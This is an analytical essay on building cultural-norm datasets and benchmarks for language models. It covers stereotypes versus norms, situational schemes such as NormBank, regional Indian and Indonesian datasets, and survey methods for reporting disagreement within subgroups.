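People in the American Midwest tend to say "pop" where others say "soda", so the word is evidence of where a speaker comes from. Linguists call this a first-order index, and it works even if no one has ever remarked on it. Once people do remark on it, "Midwesterners say pop" becomes something Americans know, repeat and joke about, whichever word they use themselves. This common knowledge is a higher-order index, an association about the first association.

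Zhou and colleagues then look at what text-mining projects collect. The typical record has the form "in this group, this belief is widely accepted" and comes from somebody's remark about a group, often in a post about culture shock. Such records therefore capture talk about "pop" rather than its use. The linguist William Labov defined a stereotype as a form that people openly discuss in this way. The mined records are therefore stereotypes, and they mainly document the outlook of whoever wrote the posts.

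If this argument is right, mined data should lack the norms nobody comments on, which may be the ones people follow most reliably. The data should also lag behind changes in behaviour, since people can keep talking about a behaviour after it stops. A dataset builder can check both predictions. Zhou and colleagues cite the "authentic" Pittsburgher, whom people describe as unpretentious, hospitable and fond of sports. This image grew out of the city's industrial working class and its immigrant families, but many residents now work in health care or higher education.

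Zhou and colleagues state their conclusion inconsistently. They write that these projects "can only learn stereotypes", but a few paragraphs later they write that the projects are "primarily studying" stereotypes and learn about the cultures themselves incidentally. Their reasoning supports only the second, weaker claim. A stereotype in Labov's sense can also be true. Midwesterners really do say "pop", and Zhou and colleagues accept that talked-about associations remain useful because they grew out of real ones. Their argument therefore doesn't show that the stereotypes are false or insulting, though some readers may take the word to mean that.

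The strength of the argument also depends on what the miners keep. CANDLE kept generics and discarded first-hand reports such as "I visited Germany to eat currywurst". A project that kept such reports would have evidence of behaviour rather than remarks about Germans, though the evidence would be patchy and skewed towards people who post online. Zhou and colleagues suggest studying comment threads in which people invoke a norm or argue about it. The argument is therefore strongest against collections of generic sentences, and against language models prompted to produce more of them, which Zhou and colleagues include among their targets.

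The charge of essentialism barely applies to surveys that ask people about themselves. If a thousand Egyptians each state whether they left food on the plate the last time they were guests, nobody has generalised about Egyptians until the researcher adds up the answers. People may misremember or give answers that make them look good, and the sample may miss whole regions, but these problems are separate from essentialism and need different remedies. The charge applies more to surveys that ask "What do people in your country do?", because that question invites respondents to repeat common knowledge.

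Annotators usually answer that second sort of question. An Indian crowdworker who confirms that Indians touch their elders' feet is reporting what she believes about Indians, which may come from her own family or from films. The same is true of the community members who review a Cultural Atlas profile. The argument from indexicality therefore applies to much of the data that builders regard as the safe alternative to mining.

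Annotators' beliefs can, however, be evidence of a social norm in the strict sense, because such a norm consists partly of beliefs about what others do and expect. If most people at an Egyptian table believe that Egyptians expect a guest to leave some food, that belief helps sustain the norm, even if none of them privately cares. The same belief among Australians has no such effect in Egypt. A statement can thus be evidence of a norm when it comes from the reference group, but only of a reputation when it comes from outsiders. CultureBank's share of agreement mixes these two kinds of evidence.

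### Six faults in twenty benchmarks

AlKhamissi and colleagues applied the anthropological critique to the benchmarks. They hand-picked 20, including several that test models for social bias, read them closely, and checked each for six faults. The counts below come from their table, which has 21 rows rather than 20.

| Fault | What the builders do | Benchmarks marked |
|---|---|---|
| Platform bias | Draw on sites such as Reddit or Wikipedia, where Western, urban men are over-represented | 20 |
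| Nation as culture | Assume that national borders enclose one culture | 6 |
| Annotators as representatives | Let a few annotators speak for a whole group | 16 |
| Moral simplification | Reduce moral judgement to a scale or a yes-or-no answer | 7 |
| Assumed consensus | Treat the aggregate judgement as the correct one | 6 |
| Missing context | Strip a question of its history and setting | 4 |

Consensus is the fault closest to Abu-Lughod's complaint. In Social Chemistry 101, a collection of everyday American judgements about right and wrong, annotators gave varied explanations for their answers, but according to AlKhamissi and colleagues the models train on the most common ones. The builders had evidence of disagreement and treated it as noise. None of the six columns covers the treatment of culture as static, although AlKhamissi and colleagues criticise benchmarks for this elsewhere.

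The marks in the table are less reliable than the descriptions. NormAd is not marked for treating nations as cultures, though it sorts all its situations by country. It is marked for platform bias, though its rules come from an edited Australian guide. The text names three benchmarks as examples of missing context, but the table doesn't mark two of them, BBQ and CASA, for that flaw. AlKhamissi and colleagues state that they wanted conceptual clarity and not statistical coverage, so 6 in 21 should not be read as the share of cultural benchmarks that confuse nations with cultures. Applying the standard used for SeaExam to NormAd would also raise the count to seven.

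Despite their critique, they accept that the nation can remain a useful category, for instance where regulation differs, and propose that builders treat it as one layer among several.

### The same pair as knowledge and as harm

AlKhamissi and colleagues sort benchmarks by how they frame culture, and two of their four categories are in tension. A model does well under "culture as knowledge" if it recalls what is typical of a group, but does badly under "culture as bias" if it links a group with what people consider typical of it. Zhou and colleagues found the same split among the 57 papers they reviewed. The CultureBank paper lists the possible presence of stereotypes as a limitation, while other teams deliberately collect stereotypes so that developers can train models not to produce them.

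SeeGULL, which Akshita Jha and colleagues released in 2023, belongs to the second kind of project. It pairs group names with attributes and covers identities from 178 countries. Language models proposed the pairs, and raters around the world judged whether each was a stereotype that people in their society held. Other annotations score how offensive each pair is. Many norm datasets are also made using language models, country labels and human raters.

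The pairing of "Germans" with "punctual" would be an acceptable entry in either a norm dataset or a stereotype dataset. A model can use the norm entry to advise a visitor to Berlin to be on time, while the stereotype entry marks an association that the model should not apply to a German about whom it has no other information. A developer who trained a model on the norm dataset and tested it on the stereotype dataset could therefore find it penalised for an association it learned in training.

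Grammar helps a little in distinguishing statements of norms from stereotypes. "Germans are punctual" describes a kind of person, while "in Germany, guests arrive on time for dinner" describes conduct on an occasion. But many norm records use the first form, and a stereotype can easily take the second. Accuracy and tone do not distinguish them either, because a stereotype can be accurate and many stereotypes, such as punctuality, are flattering.

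The better distinction is between the questions that raters answered. SeeGULL's raters judged whether an association exists in people's minds, so a "yes" is evidence about what people associate with Germans and leaves open what Germans do. A norm dataset needs raters to confirm that Germans expect punctuality of one another and mind when someone is late. Builders who ask only whether a statement sounds plausible, as the CANDLE project asked its crowdworkers, will also get a "yes" for well-known stereotypes, because familiarity is enough to make them plausible. They then collect the same kind of judgement as SeeGULL but label it differently.

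How a pairing of a group with a trait is used also matters. Telling a traveller that hosts in Munich dislike lateness uses it on an occasion where the expectation is relevant. Someone could also use it to assume that a job applicant called Jürgen will be punctual, but this applies the trait to an individual and would be unfair to a rival applicant called Giovanni even if the averages were right. A bare pairing permits both inferences, and blocking the second would require recording who expects what of whom, and on what occasion.

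## Tying norms to situations instead of nations

The idea behind situational norms is that much of what looks like a national norm is a norm for a setting and a role. A dataset that records who expects what of whom should therefore name the setting and role first. Interviewers expect job applicants to be on time in Munich, Manila and Montreal, but the host of a large party in Munich may not mind if guests arrive an hour late. The statement "Germans are punctual" leaves out the difference between the interview and the party and presents punctuality as a German trait.

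Research on language gives a rough idea of how much the situation can matter. Caplan, Chakraborty and Goldwasser (2025), in *SPLITS! Flexible Sociocultural Linguistic Investigation at Scale*, sorted 9.7 million Reddit posts by the writer's social group and by topic. Among users they classed as Black, 3.16% of posts about hip-hop contained features of African American Vernacular English, compared with 0.33% of posts about professional matters. Among users from the other groups, 2.00% of posts about hip-hop did. The rate differed much more between topics than between groups, so a record of the group alone would have missed the larger difference. However, these are habits of speech, not norms, and people who discuss hip-hop may be quoting lyrics.

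### How NormBank describes a situation

Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) built the *NormBank* dataset around situations. Their scheme, SCENE, divides a situation into five parts. They borrowed it from the sociologist Erving Goffman, who in 1959 compared social life to theatre. In his account, people play roles before an audience, in a setting that determines what counts as staying in character.

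| Part | What it covers | Number of entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | The place where people interact | 129 | café, bus, hospital |
| Environment | Country, crowding, noise, weather, time, holidays, formality | 404 | night, not crowded |
| Role | A person's part in the setting | 928 | customer, barista |
| Attribute | Age, gender, religion, class, diet, passing states | 578 | adult, vegan, dizzy |
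| Behaviour | What a person does | about 113 per setting | drinking coffee |

Ziems and colleagues took the settings from ConceptNet, a general knowledge base, and from a catalogue of film scenes. They used GPT-3 to generate the roles and behaviours, and also prompted it for behaviour that people would not expect, so that the list would go beyond the obvious.

Earlier projects mostly started from a short story and had annotators state the norm. Ziems and colleagues instead gave annotators a setting and a behaviour, such as spitting at a dentist's office, and asked them to think of circumstances that would make it "expected", "okay" or "unexpected". Annotators wrote these circumstances as conditions joined by AND and OR, choosing from menus or typing their own. For example, spitting is unexpected if the person is the dentist, OR if the person is a patient AND is checking in.

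A qualifying test checked that workers could reason about combined conditions. One question proposed that eating shrimp in a restaurant is unexpected if a person is Jewish AND Hindu AND vegan AND vegetarian. Workers had to reject this because hardly anyone meets all four conditions, and the rule should have used OR. They had to accept that eating shrimp is okay if a person is none of the four.

The three labels describe expectations, not moral judgements, but they blur a distinction that Bicchieri's account depends on. "Expected" covers both what people are obliged to do and what they are thought likely to do, while "unexpected" covers both what is forbidden and what is very unlikely. If a record marked singing on a bus as unexpected, a reader could not tell whether the other passengers would object or just be surprised.

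Adding one constraint can reverse a norm. A customer in a café is welcome to drink coffee, but a barista on duty is not, nor is a child in a classroom. Ziems and colleagues call such norms non-monotonic, a term from logic for conclusions that new information can cancel. Their example of a waiter shows that the norm for a combination of constraints cannot simply be worked out from the norms for each constraint. It is normally fine for a waiter to drink soda, and fine to drink soda while working, but not for a waiter to drink soda while actively working.

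The finished collection has 155,423 norms covering 70,215 situations, with an average of 2.6 constraints per norm. Independent evaluators found that all the constraints could be true at once in 82.5% of the records they checked, but they considered only 55% of the situations correctly labelled. That is low for an answer key, even if much of the disagreement comes from differences between annotators, as Ziems and colleagues believe. For example, one annotator marked honouring one's ancestors as normal for Cambodians at Cambodian New Year, while another, who did not know the custom, marked it as unexpected.

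A small language model called RoBERTa could still learn patterns in the records. After training on most of them, it chose the same label as NormBank for 75.4% of records whose pairing of setting and behaviour it had not seen. This result does not show whether people in a café, for example, would agree with the labels. Training on NormBank first also raised the model's accuracy on a separate test of moral dilemmas from 64.3% to 71.1%.

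### From a country name to an explicit rule

In NormAd, Rao and colleagues gave models the same situation with one of three kinds of context. For Michael's empty plate, a model might receive only the word "Egypt", "Egypt" with the value of respecting the host's effort, or the explicit rule about leaving a little food.

| Context | Accuracy of the best models | Accuracy of people |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 51–56% | not tested |
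| Country and value | 59–63% | 91.6% |
| Explicit rule | 71–88% | 95.6% |

Each question has three possible answers, so random guessing would be right about a third of the time. The human results come from small groups of graduate students. Two Indian students answered 480 questions with the explicit rule. Three students each from India, China and South Korea answered 12 questions about their own country, given the country and value. GPT-4's score of 87.6% with the rule may be inflated because a version of GPT-4 wrote the questions.

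The models, which include GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, did much better when the prompt contained the norm than when they had to recall it from only a country's name. They are now several generations old, but the pattern is still informative. It supports making norms explicit more than making them situational, because no version of the test added or removed a setting or role. Stating the rule also comes close to stating the answer, so the task becomes mostly reading comprehension.

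Even then, the models tended to find norms where none applied. When a situation had nothing to do with the rule, the better models answered correctly only 42% of the time on average, compared with 98% for the students. The models did worst on gifts, where the rules often depend on details such as the number of items, their colour and how the giver presents them. Rao and colleagues suggest letting users specify their own norms and values in a future version, which would make the country name less important.

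### Matching situations across two countries

Comparing national customs can mislead if one country's list comes from offices and the other's from family meals. In *Sociocultural Norm Similarities and Differences*, CH-Wang and colleagues (2023) dealt with this by aligning Chinese and American norms for matching situations. They studied descriptive norms, meaning what people do rather than what they think people should do, and adapted the "rule of thumb" format of Social Chemistry 101.

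Suppose one list of norms describes Chinese colleagues arguing over who pays for lunch, and another describes American couples splitting the bill on a first date. A reader might conclude that the two countries have opposite customs about money. If both lists described lunch with a colleague, the norms might differ, agree or concern different things, such as who pays and who chooses the restaurant. But matching situations requires judgement, because lunch with a colleague may be routine in one office and a favour to a superior in another. The comparison still assigns each norm to one of two countries, so it controls for the situation but not for region or class.

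The video dataset by Varimalla and colleagues also combines situations with country labels. Each record briefly describes the setting and the hierarchy between the people in it, then gives the specific norm and the person it applies to. Their instructions to Gemini distinguished an informal "Ooops!" from a formal apology. In both countries, annotators agreed most about whether characters had followed a norm when the clip came from a workplace drama. Formal settings may have clearer rules, but with only one such show per country, the higher agreement could just as well be due to the scripts.

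### What 90 societies made of the same situations

The Global Study of Everyday Norms used identical situations on a far larger scale. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2025) reports its survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies. The survey covered 15 behaviors, such as laughing, eating, flirting and arguing, in each of ten situations, including a funeral, a library, a job interview, a bus and a party. Each participant rated the appropriateness of a random selection of the 150 combinations on a six-point scale, which the researchers recoded to run from −2.5 (extremely inappropriate) to 2.5 (extremely appropriate). On average, about 54 people in a society rated each combination.

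Societies largely agreed on which combinations of behavior and situation are more acceptable than others. *How we Mapped the Unwritten Rules of Human Behavior Across 90 Societies* reports that ratings varied much more between combinations within one society than between societies for one combination. This surprised the researchers, because discussions of norms usually focus on cultural differences.

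This result counts against the view that knowing the country is most of what it takes to know the norm. But it compares society with behaviour and situation combined, so it doesn't show how much the situation matters on its own. If people everywhere dislike shouting more than talking, whatever the situation, that difference comes from the behaviour. Mälardalen University's press release *Global study reveals similarities and differences between everyday norms* (2025) goes further and describes the differences in norms as depending mainly on the situation.

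The survey also asked participants to choose the main reason why someone might disapprove of a behaviour in a given situation, for instance that it was vulgar, inconsiderate or lacking in sense. Eriksson and colleagues calculated how much of the variation in each complaint the behaviour alone explained, and treated the rest as dependence on the situation. The rest was 9% for vulgarity, 60% for inconsiderateness and 79% for lacking sense. People who find kissing vulgar tend to find it so in most places, whereas laughing out loud bothers others in a library but hardly at a party. The case for recording norms by situation is therefore stronger for rules about disturbing others than for rules about decency. However, these percentages don't measure how strongly people disapprove.

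The country still made a difference. Eriksson and colleagues scored each society on how far its people put concerns such as care and fairness above loyalty, authority and purity. The scores ran from −1.9 in Ethiopia to 1.3 in Sweden, and each additional point was associated with overall ratings 0.28 higher. Across the full range, that is a difference of about 0.9 points on a scale that spans five. Yet the more permissive societies were stricter about behaviour that people consider inconsiderate in a particular situation. The researchers report that societies with stricter norms for talking at the movies have looser ones for laughing in the park, so recording a country as "strict" would be wrong for one of these behaviours.

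The choice of items affects how much situations appear to matter. A list that includes both funerals and parties guarantees big contrasts, and ten kinds of dinner would probably have produced smaller ones. The survey also left out kissing in Saudi Arabia, and both kissing and flirting in Kuwait, where opinions might have been furthest from the global average.

The participants were young, with a mean age of 27, and more than half were students. Student averages and full-sample averages were almost identical in 54 societies, according to *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026), which mainly tests models against these data. This is only mildly reassuring, because students make up much of the full sample. Older and poorer people may have different views.

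### Rewriting the rule about the plate

The statement that Egyptians leave a little food on the plate can be used to test the approach. The first step is to choose a behaviour, here finishing everything, because a guest might worry about doing that. The second is to choose a setting. The Cultural Atlas gives its advice for a meal that somebody else provides, so a private home fits and a canteen doesn't. The roles are therefore a guest who eats and a host who may form an opinion.

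The record then needs a judgement. The Atlas presents leaving some food only as a compliment, so finishing everything should be rated "okay" on NormBank's scale, not unacceptable as it is in NormAd's answer key.

The country comes last, split into two fields, one for the place of the meal and one for the host's background.

| Field | Entry | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Finishes everything on the plate | Reverse of the Atlas's advice |
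| Setting | Meal in a private home | Implied by the advice |
| Roles | Guest and host | Implied by the advice |
| Judgement | Okay, though leaving a little is a compliment | Atlas |
| Host's background | Egyptian | Atlas |
| Place of the meal | Unknown | |
| Family lunch or formal dinner | Unknown | |
| How well guest and host know each other | Unknown | |
| Region, religion and generation | Unknown | |
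| Year in which the norm held | Unknown | |

Half the entries are unknown. The original sentence had the same gaps, but no empty fields to show them. Writing "unknown" is important because in a scheme like NormBank's, leaving a constraint out means that the norm holds regardless of it. An interviewer could fill some gaps by asking Egyptian hosts when an empty plate would bother them. The year should have a field too, because norms can change. Eriksson and colleagues compared their results with a survey from about 20 years earlier and found that crying had become more acceptable in all 22 societies compared, but flirting in only 18% of them.

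### Too many situations to list

An obvious objection is that there are too many situations to cover. NormBank has 129 settings with about 113 behaviours each, which makes some 14,500 pairs. Including the average of 5.5 roles per setting gives about 80,000 combinations, and including 195 countries gives nearly 16 million. Age, religion and weather would add more. Even if each of NormBank's norms covered a different one of those 16 million combinations, the collection would cover about 1% of them.

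However, a builder can record a general norm and add an exception only where some feature changes the answer, instead of filling in every combination. The agreement in the Global Study suggests that the country will change the answer only slightly for many everyday norms. A builder can also use models to predict answers for missing combinations, although at RoBERTa's accuracy, one prediction in four would be wrong.

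Exceptions are hard to find because two conditions that are harmless separately can cause a problem together, as in the example of the waiter with the soda. A builder therefore cannot assume that an unexamined combination follows the general norm. A shortage of data also limits this approach, as it limits any attempt to divide a population into finer groups.

### Old labels in new fields

A situational record can still carry a country label. NormBank's environmental constraints include "country of operation", which Ziems and colleagues describe as a proxy for regional cultural differences. Generalisations about a people can also be attached to a religion or culture instead of a country. To illustrate how norms change, Ziems and colleagues claim that Islamic cultural contexts forbid dancing in public with the opposite sex, which treats Muslims from Senegal to Indonesia as one group. They also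 tell workers, in the qualifying question about shrimp, that Hinduism disallows shellfish, although prawn curry is a favourite among Hindus in Bengal.

Recording a norm in separate fields makes claims about groups easier to test. A dataset builder can remove "Hindu" from the record about shrimp, then ask Hindu diners from several regions whether the label is needed. This is harder with the sentence "Hindus don't eat shellfish", which has no separate field to remove. The record should still include the country where it changes the answer, as it may for talking at the movies.

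Leaving the country out causes a different problem in NormBank. All its annotators were English speakers living in the United States in 2022. By Ziems and colleagues' count, only 24% of the norms mention an identity such as country, religion, gender or class. The other 76% name no country, so a developer could easily mistake American expectations about cafés and classrooms for universal ones. When annotators do specify Cambodia, they are mostly describing it as outsiders.

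Ziems and colleagues acknowledge these limits, warn against using the collection for advice, and ask others to extend it with annotators from elsewhere. The Global Study shows that researchers can ask local people in many countries about the same situations, but it covered 150 combinations rather than 70,000 situations.

### Who chooses the features

Someone also has to decide which features of a situation matter. For NormBank, Ziems and colleagues took most categories from earlier studies and used GPT-3 to supply the roles. Annotators could add what was missing, and their suggestions led to a new category for restrictions such as formality, religiosity and "adults only". About 94% of the constraints annotators used fit the scheme, but that figure may overstate its coverage because people tend to choose from the options they are given. The researchers also paid a bonus for each constraint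 a worker added, so workers may have added some for the money.

An Egyptian host might care about something that isn't on any of the menus, such as whether the guest is about to marry into the family. The Global Study asked collaborators in each country to report behaviours or situations that would be irrelevant there, which can remove bad items but does not identify missing ones. An open question, such as "When would this be fine, and when would it not?", lets respondents choose the features, but makes their replies harder to compare between countries. Ziems and colleagues encourage NormBank users to let people audit the norms that affect them. For the plate, that would mean letting Egyptian hosts change the fields as well as the entries.

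## Conditioning norms on region, class, religion and generation

The rewritten record about the Egyptian plate had an empty field for region, religion and generation. Supporters of subgroup-conditioned norms want dataset builders to fill such fields. They still assign norms to groups, but they want the groups to be smaller than countries and the records to show how much each group's members disagree. Chakraborty and colleagues read what researchers in the field propose for future work and found that many ask for finer geographic categories and combinations of identities, and many want to treat culture as a distribution instead of a single label.

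Dividing a country into groups and reporting how answers vary are separate changes. A builder can divide India into states and still store one answer for each state, or keep India whole and report that 60% of respondents gave one answer and 40% another. So far, builders have divided countries much more often than they have reported the share of respondents who gave each answer.

### Five regions of India

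Madhusudan, More and colleagues (2026), in *Common to Whom?*, tested whether the label "India" hides regional customs. They recruited five people from each of five regions (North, South, East, West and Central) through an online platform. All 25 had spent most of their lives in their region, and each answered 611 questions on topics such as gifts, food, festivals and traffic. If at least four of a region's five participants gave equivalent answers to a question, that became the region's answer. Otherwise, the region was marked "N/A" for that question.

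Only 132 of the questions had an answer from all five regions, and the five answers matched on 52 of these, or 39.4%. For example, the most common gift for new parents was jewellery in the North, bangles in the South, and clothes in the East and West. For games at harvest festivals, Southerners named jallikattu, a bull-taming contest, and people from Central India named kite flying. The regions agreed most about traffic, but they all gave the same answer to only two of the 109 questions about festivals and rituals.

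This is good evidence against assuming that there is one Indian answer, but 39.4% probably understates how much the regions share. Madhusudan and colleagues counted "silk" and "silk and cotton" as different answers to a question about auspicious fabrics. Small panels can also make a national disagreement look like a regional one. Suppose 70% of people in every region would give one answer and 30% another. A random panel of five would then have a 53% chance of at least four votes for the common answer and a 3% chance of at least four for the rarer one. Among the questions on which all five panels reached a verdict, about a quarter would still show a regional split. Madhusudan and colleagues found a split on 61%, so sampling chance is unlikely to explain the whole result.

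Distance between regions mattered less than one might expect. The most similar pair, North and Central, agreed on 68.3% of the questions that both could answer, while the least similar pair, South and East, agreed on 60.1%.

People within each region also disagreed. The final dataset has 515 questions and excludes another 96 on which no region had enough agreement to record an answer. Among the 515, a region still had no agreed answer 37% of the time, ranging from 31% in the West to 46% in the East. The dataset omits the competing answers in these cases, so a region that split three to two has the same entry as one where five people gave five different answers.

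### Provinces and states with one right answer

Other datasets for large countries remove disagreement even more thoroughly. For *IndoCulture*, Koto, Mahendra and colleagues (2024) recruited two local writers in each of 11 Indonesian provinces. Each writer wrote short situations with three possible endings, one of them correct, and then answered the other's items. Koto and colleagues assumed that any item the second writer got wrong was mistaken or ambiguous, and discarded it. This first check removed 361 of 3,162 items. Many probably were mistakes, since the second writer could look up the answer, but some may have described customs on which people from the same province differ. The reported score of 100% for local people follows from this filter, so it isn't evidence that people in Aceh or Bali agree with one another.

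Naming the province improved GPT-4's accuracy more than naming the country did. GPT-4 chose the correct ending for 69.1% of items without a location, 71.8% when the prompt named Indonesia, and 75.9% when it named the province. Many of the smaller models gained little or nothing from either. The benefit of naming the province would probably be smaller for ordinary manners, because 76% of the items describe something specific to one province.

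*SANSKRITI* (Maji, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) is the largest of these collections, with 21,853 multiple-choice questions about India's 28 states and 8 union territories. Annotators wrote the questions from sources including Wikipedia, travel sites and a newspaper. One of the four question types asks which state is known for a certain practice. A model answers such questions well if it has learned what people associate with each state, which is the kind of knowledge that Zhou and colleagues call stereotypes. The format also cannot show that two states share a practice or that people within one state disagree about it.

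In *DOSA*, Seth, Ahuja and colleagues (2024) offer a reason to prefer Indian states to broad regions: the government redrew state borders in 1956 largely along linguistic lines. They collected 615 "social artifacts", such as dishes, crafts and festivals, from people who identified with 18 states. But participants within large states, including Karnataka and Uttar Pradesh, gave different names to the same things and sometimes described different uses for them. Some artifacts were also similar across neighbouring states. State labels, like country labels, therefore obscure both variation within their borders and similarities across them.

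For Arabic, a country label can be more specific than the alternatives. The resources Chakraborty and colleagues list include the Saudi-Alignment benchmark, which covers norms in a single country, and PalmX, which tests knowledge of Arabic and Islamic culture. A Saudi test is more precise than one for "Middle Eastern culture", but it still groups a banker in Jeddah with a farmer near the Yemeni border.

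### Region is covered, class and generation hardly at all

None of the four Indian and Indonesian datasets breaks down its answers by class, religion or generation. Madhusudan and colleagues leave religion, caste, gender and urban-rural differences to future work. Region is probably the most common division because people state it readily and official maps supply the categories. Caste and income are much more awkward to ask about.

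Seth and colleagues tried to recruit people from different castes and income groups, partly through public universities that reserve places for disadvantaged groups. But they chose not to ask participants for demographic details, so that people would feel comfortable talking about their identity. Although the participants may well have been diverse, nobody can use DOSA to compare how students from different castes described a festival.

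These datasets often include religion and ethnicity as topics but have no separate field for them. One IndoCulture item labeled "Papua" is about a pregnant woman of the Korowai, one of the many peoples who live there. The item's text names the Korowai, but a developer who sorts the data by location would list the custom under Papua, a label that covers six provinces.

Older people are largely missing as informants. IndoCulture's writers were between 21 and 35, and SANSKRITI's annotators were between 20 and 45. This is a serious gap for topics such as weddings, mourning and inheritance, where the people whose disapproval matters most may be over 60. A young writer can report what her grandmother expects, but her grandmother may have since relaxed those rules.

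Many records also describe things other than norms. In a sample of 200 IndoCulture items, annotators found a norm in 37.5% and an artifact, such as a garment or an instrument, in 42.5%. Regional coverage is therefore better for dress and music than for norms such as who may object to what.

### Comparing groups on the same topic

SPLITS!, the Reddit dataset that supplied the hip-hop example, goes beyond region to cover six groups: Black users, Jewish users, teachers, construction workers, Catholics, and a combined group of Hindus, Sikhs and Jains. Caplan and colleagues compare these groups only within one topic at a time, out of 89, and present this as a safeguard against essentialism. If teachers and construction workers use different words when discussing health care, the finding applies only to that discussion and does not describe teachers in general.

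The safeguard doesn't settle who counts as a member of a group. Reddit accounts rarely state a religion, so Caplan and colleagues identified forums that almost only members of a group use, such as one for Catholic dating. They then gave each user a score for "group-ness":

group-ness(u) = Σₛ log(1 + cᵤₛ)

Here cᵤₛ is the number of posts by user u in forum s, and the sum runs over all the group's forums. A user with 100 posts in one Catholic forum scores 4.6, while a user with 25 posts in each of four Catholic forums scores 13.0. High-scoring users more often wrote phrases such as "I am a Catholic", which suggests the measure works. It failed for a seventh group, Koreans, whose forums attracted too many non-Koreans.

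However, the formula favours people who spend time in several forums about their identity, which Caplan and colleagues acknowledge may exaggerate differences between groups. A Catholic who posts only about football is missing from the Catholic sample, and he may write about health care much as his neighbours do. Caplan and colleagues also concede that their broad categories hide diversity within each group, and that the dataset can't show how two identities combine in someone such as a Jewish teacher.

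Searching for differences between groups can also turn up false ones. Caplan and colleagues had a language model propose more than 23,000 hypotheses, each stating that one group uses certain words more than another when discussing some topic. About 2,300 passed a statistical test with a threshold of 0.025, but about 575 would be expected to pass by chance even if every hypothesis were false. When choosing which of the 2,300 to focus on, the researchers favoured those that people would find unexpected.

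In one such result, Jewish users discussing health care write about "early detection" and "preventative care" more than Catholic users do. Caplan and colleagues call this a starting point for research, and mention scholarship that contrasts Judaism's attention to the present world with Christianity's historical emphasis on the afterlife. But the two groups of users may also differ in age, income or where they live. Even with the topic held constant, explaining the difference in vocabulary by theology turns a narrow observation into a claim about what Jews and Catholics are like.

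### A record with room for disagreement

A fuller record would state what share of people agree, how many people the researchers asked, which subgroup they belong to, when they answered and where the data come from. For the Egyptian plate, it might look like this, with invented figures:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Would it bother you if a dinner guest finished everything on the plate? |
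| Setting | Dinner at the respondent's home |
| Population and sample | 1,200 adults in Egypt, chosen at random |
| Answers | Yes 30%, no 55%, depends on the guest 15% |
| Subgroup | Over 60: yes 44% (240 people) |
| Date | March 2026 |
| Source | Household interviews in Arabic |

The question is about respondents' own reactions, not those of Egyptians in general, and the option "depends on the guest" lets respondents give a conditional answer instead of a yes or no.

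A regional answer in the Indian study can rest on agreement among four people out of five. That is much weaker evidence than agreement among 960 people out of 1,200, although both are 80%. If the respondents are a random sample, a standard 95% interval runs from 38% to 96% for the panel of five and from about 78% to 82% for the larger sample.

A benchmark built from these records would need a different scoring rule. The developer could ask a model to estimate the share of hosts who would mind the empty plate, then score the estimate by its distance from 30% rather than marking it right or wrong. A model that answered 35% would score better than one that answered 90%, though neither would have picked one Egyptian reaction as correct.

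### What 108 subgroups cost

The format is practical for a country and a few large groups, but it needs much more data when a builder combines categories. For example, dividing a survey of 1,200 people by 4 regions, 3 classes, 3 religions and 3 generations gives 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 108 cells, with about 11 people in each.

The usual 95% margin of error for a percentage is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share who agree and n is the number of people. The margin is widest when p is one half. At that share, it is 2.8 percentage points for all 1,200 respondents, 5.7 points for one region of 300, and 9.8 points for one generation within a region (100 people). For a cell of 11 people, it is about 29 points, so a result of 50% is compatible with a true share from about 21% to 79%. The margin for the difference between two such cells is about 42 points.

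Reducing the margin to 5 points in every cell would require 384 people per cell, or about 41,500 in all. In practice the cells would also be unequal in size. If these characteristics were unrelated, a sample of 1,200 would contain an average of 0.2 people who belonged to a religion with 5% of the population, a region with 15%, a class with 10% and a generation with 25%. Most cells this small would be empty, and they are often the ones critics of country labels most want to see.

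Small cells also produce false discoveries. The 108 cells form 5,778 pairs. Even if all the subgroups in a country agreed, comparing every pair with a 5% false positive rate would show about 290 differences.

### Estimating small groups from larger ones

Multilevel regression with poststratification, a two-step statistical method, is a partial remedy. Political scientists use it to estimate opinion in individual American states from national polls that include only a handful of respondents from some states.

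The regression uses everyone's answers to estimate how region, class, religion and generation are each related to the norm. A cell of 11 people then benefits from the roughly 300 people who share its region, the 400 who share its religion, and so on. The word "multilevel" means that the model also estimates how much the cells differ from this general pattern, and uses that to decide how far to trust each cell's own answers. In simplified form:

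estimate = w × cell's own share + (1 − w) × prediction, with w = n/(n + s²/t²)

Here n is the number of people in the cell, s² is the variance of individual answers (about 0.25 when opinion is fairly evenly split), and t is the typical gap between a cell's true share and the prediction.

Suppose 9 of the 11 people in a cell, or 82%, would mind an empty plate, while the general pattern predicts 60%. If cells typically depart from the pattern by 10 points, s²/t² is 0.25/0.01, or 25, and w is 11/36, or about 0.31. The estimate is then 67%, closer to the predicted 60% than to the cell's own 82%. With 100 people in the cell, w would rise to 0.8. With nobody in it, the estimate would be 60%.

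Poststratification then weights the cells by their share of the population. If the estimates for a region are 40% among the young and 80% among the old, and the census counts three young people for every old one, the regional figure is 0.75 × 40 + 0.25 × 80 = 50%. Without this weighting, a survey of equal numbers of young and old people would give 60%.

The method assumes that respondents resemble the other people in their cell. If only English speakers with internet access take part, reweighting by age or region won't show what everyone else thinks. The method also needs population counts for every combination of categories, which some governments don't have. Lebanon, for example, has not held a full census since 1932, largely because the balance between its religious communities is so sensitive.

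The assumption that small groups mostly follow the general pattern is more awkward for this purpose. If 82% of that cell of 11 really would mind, the estimate of 67% is 15 points too low. The average for a region and class could almost completely hide a small sect's unusual rule about food. The method is therefore most useful for estimating gradual differences, such as those between generations, and least useful for finding unusual norms in small communities. Records should show whether a figure comes from direct answers or from a model.

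### Stereotyping smaller groups instead

"South Indians give bangles to new parents" has the same form as "Indians give jewellery", and South India contains several states with their own languages and festivals. Critics can fairly object that finer labels move essentialism from the country to smaller groups. Madhusudan and colleagues also write that they don't want their five regions to harden into cultural boundaries.

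Zhou and colleagues describe how sociolinguists, who study language in society, met the same problem. Early studies sorted speakers by broad categories such as class and gender. A second wave of researchers did fieldwork to find categories that mattered locally, but still treated membership as fixed and as defining a person's identity. Later studies look at how people claim and dispute identities. In one exchange they cite, a Latina high school student addresses another in Spanish, and the other, a member of a rival gang, retorts that her Spanish isn't good enough. A record for Latina students at the school might correctly state that Spanish is important to them, but would leave out their argument over who had the right to it.

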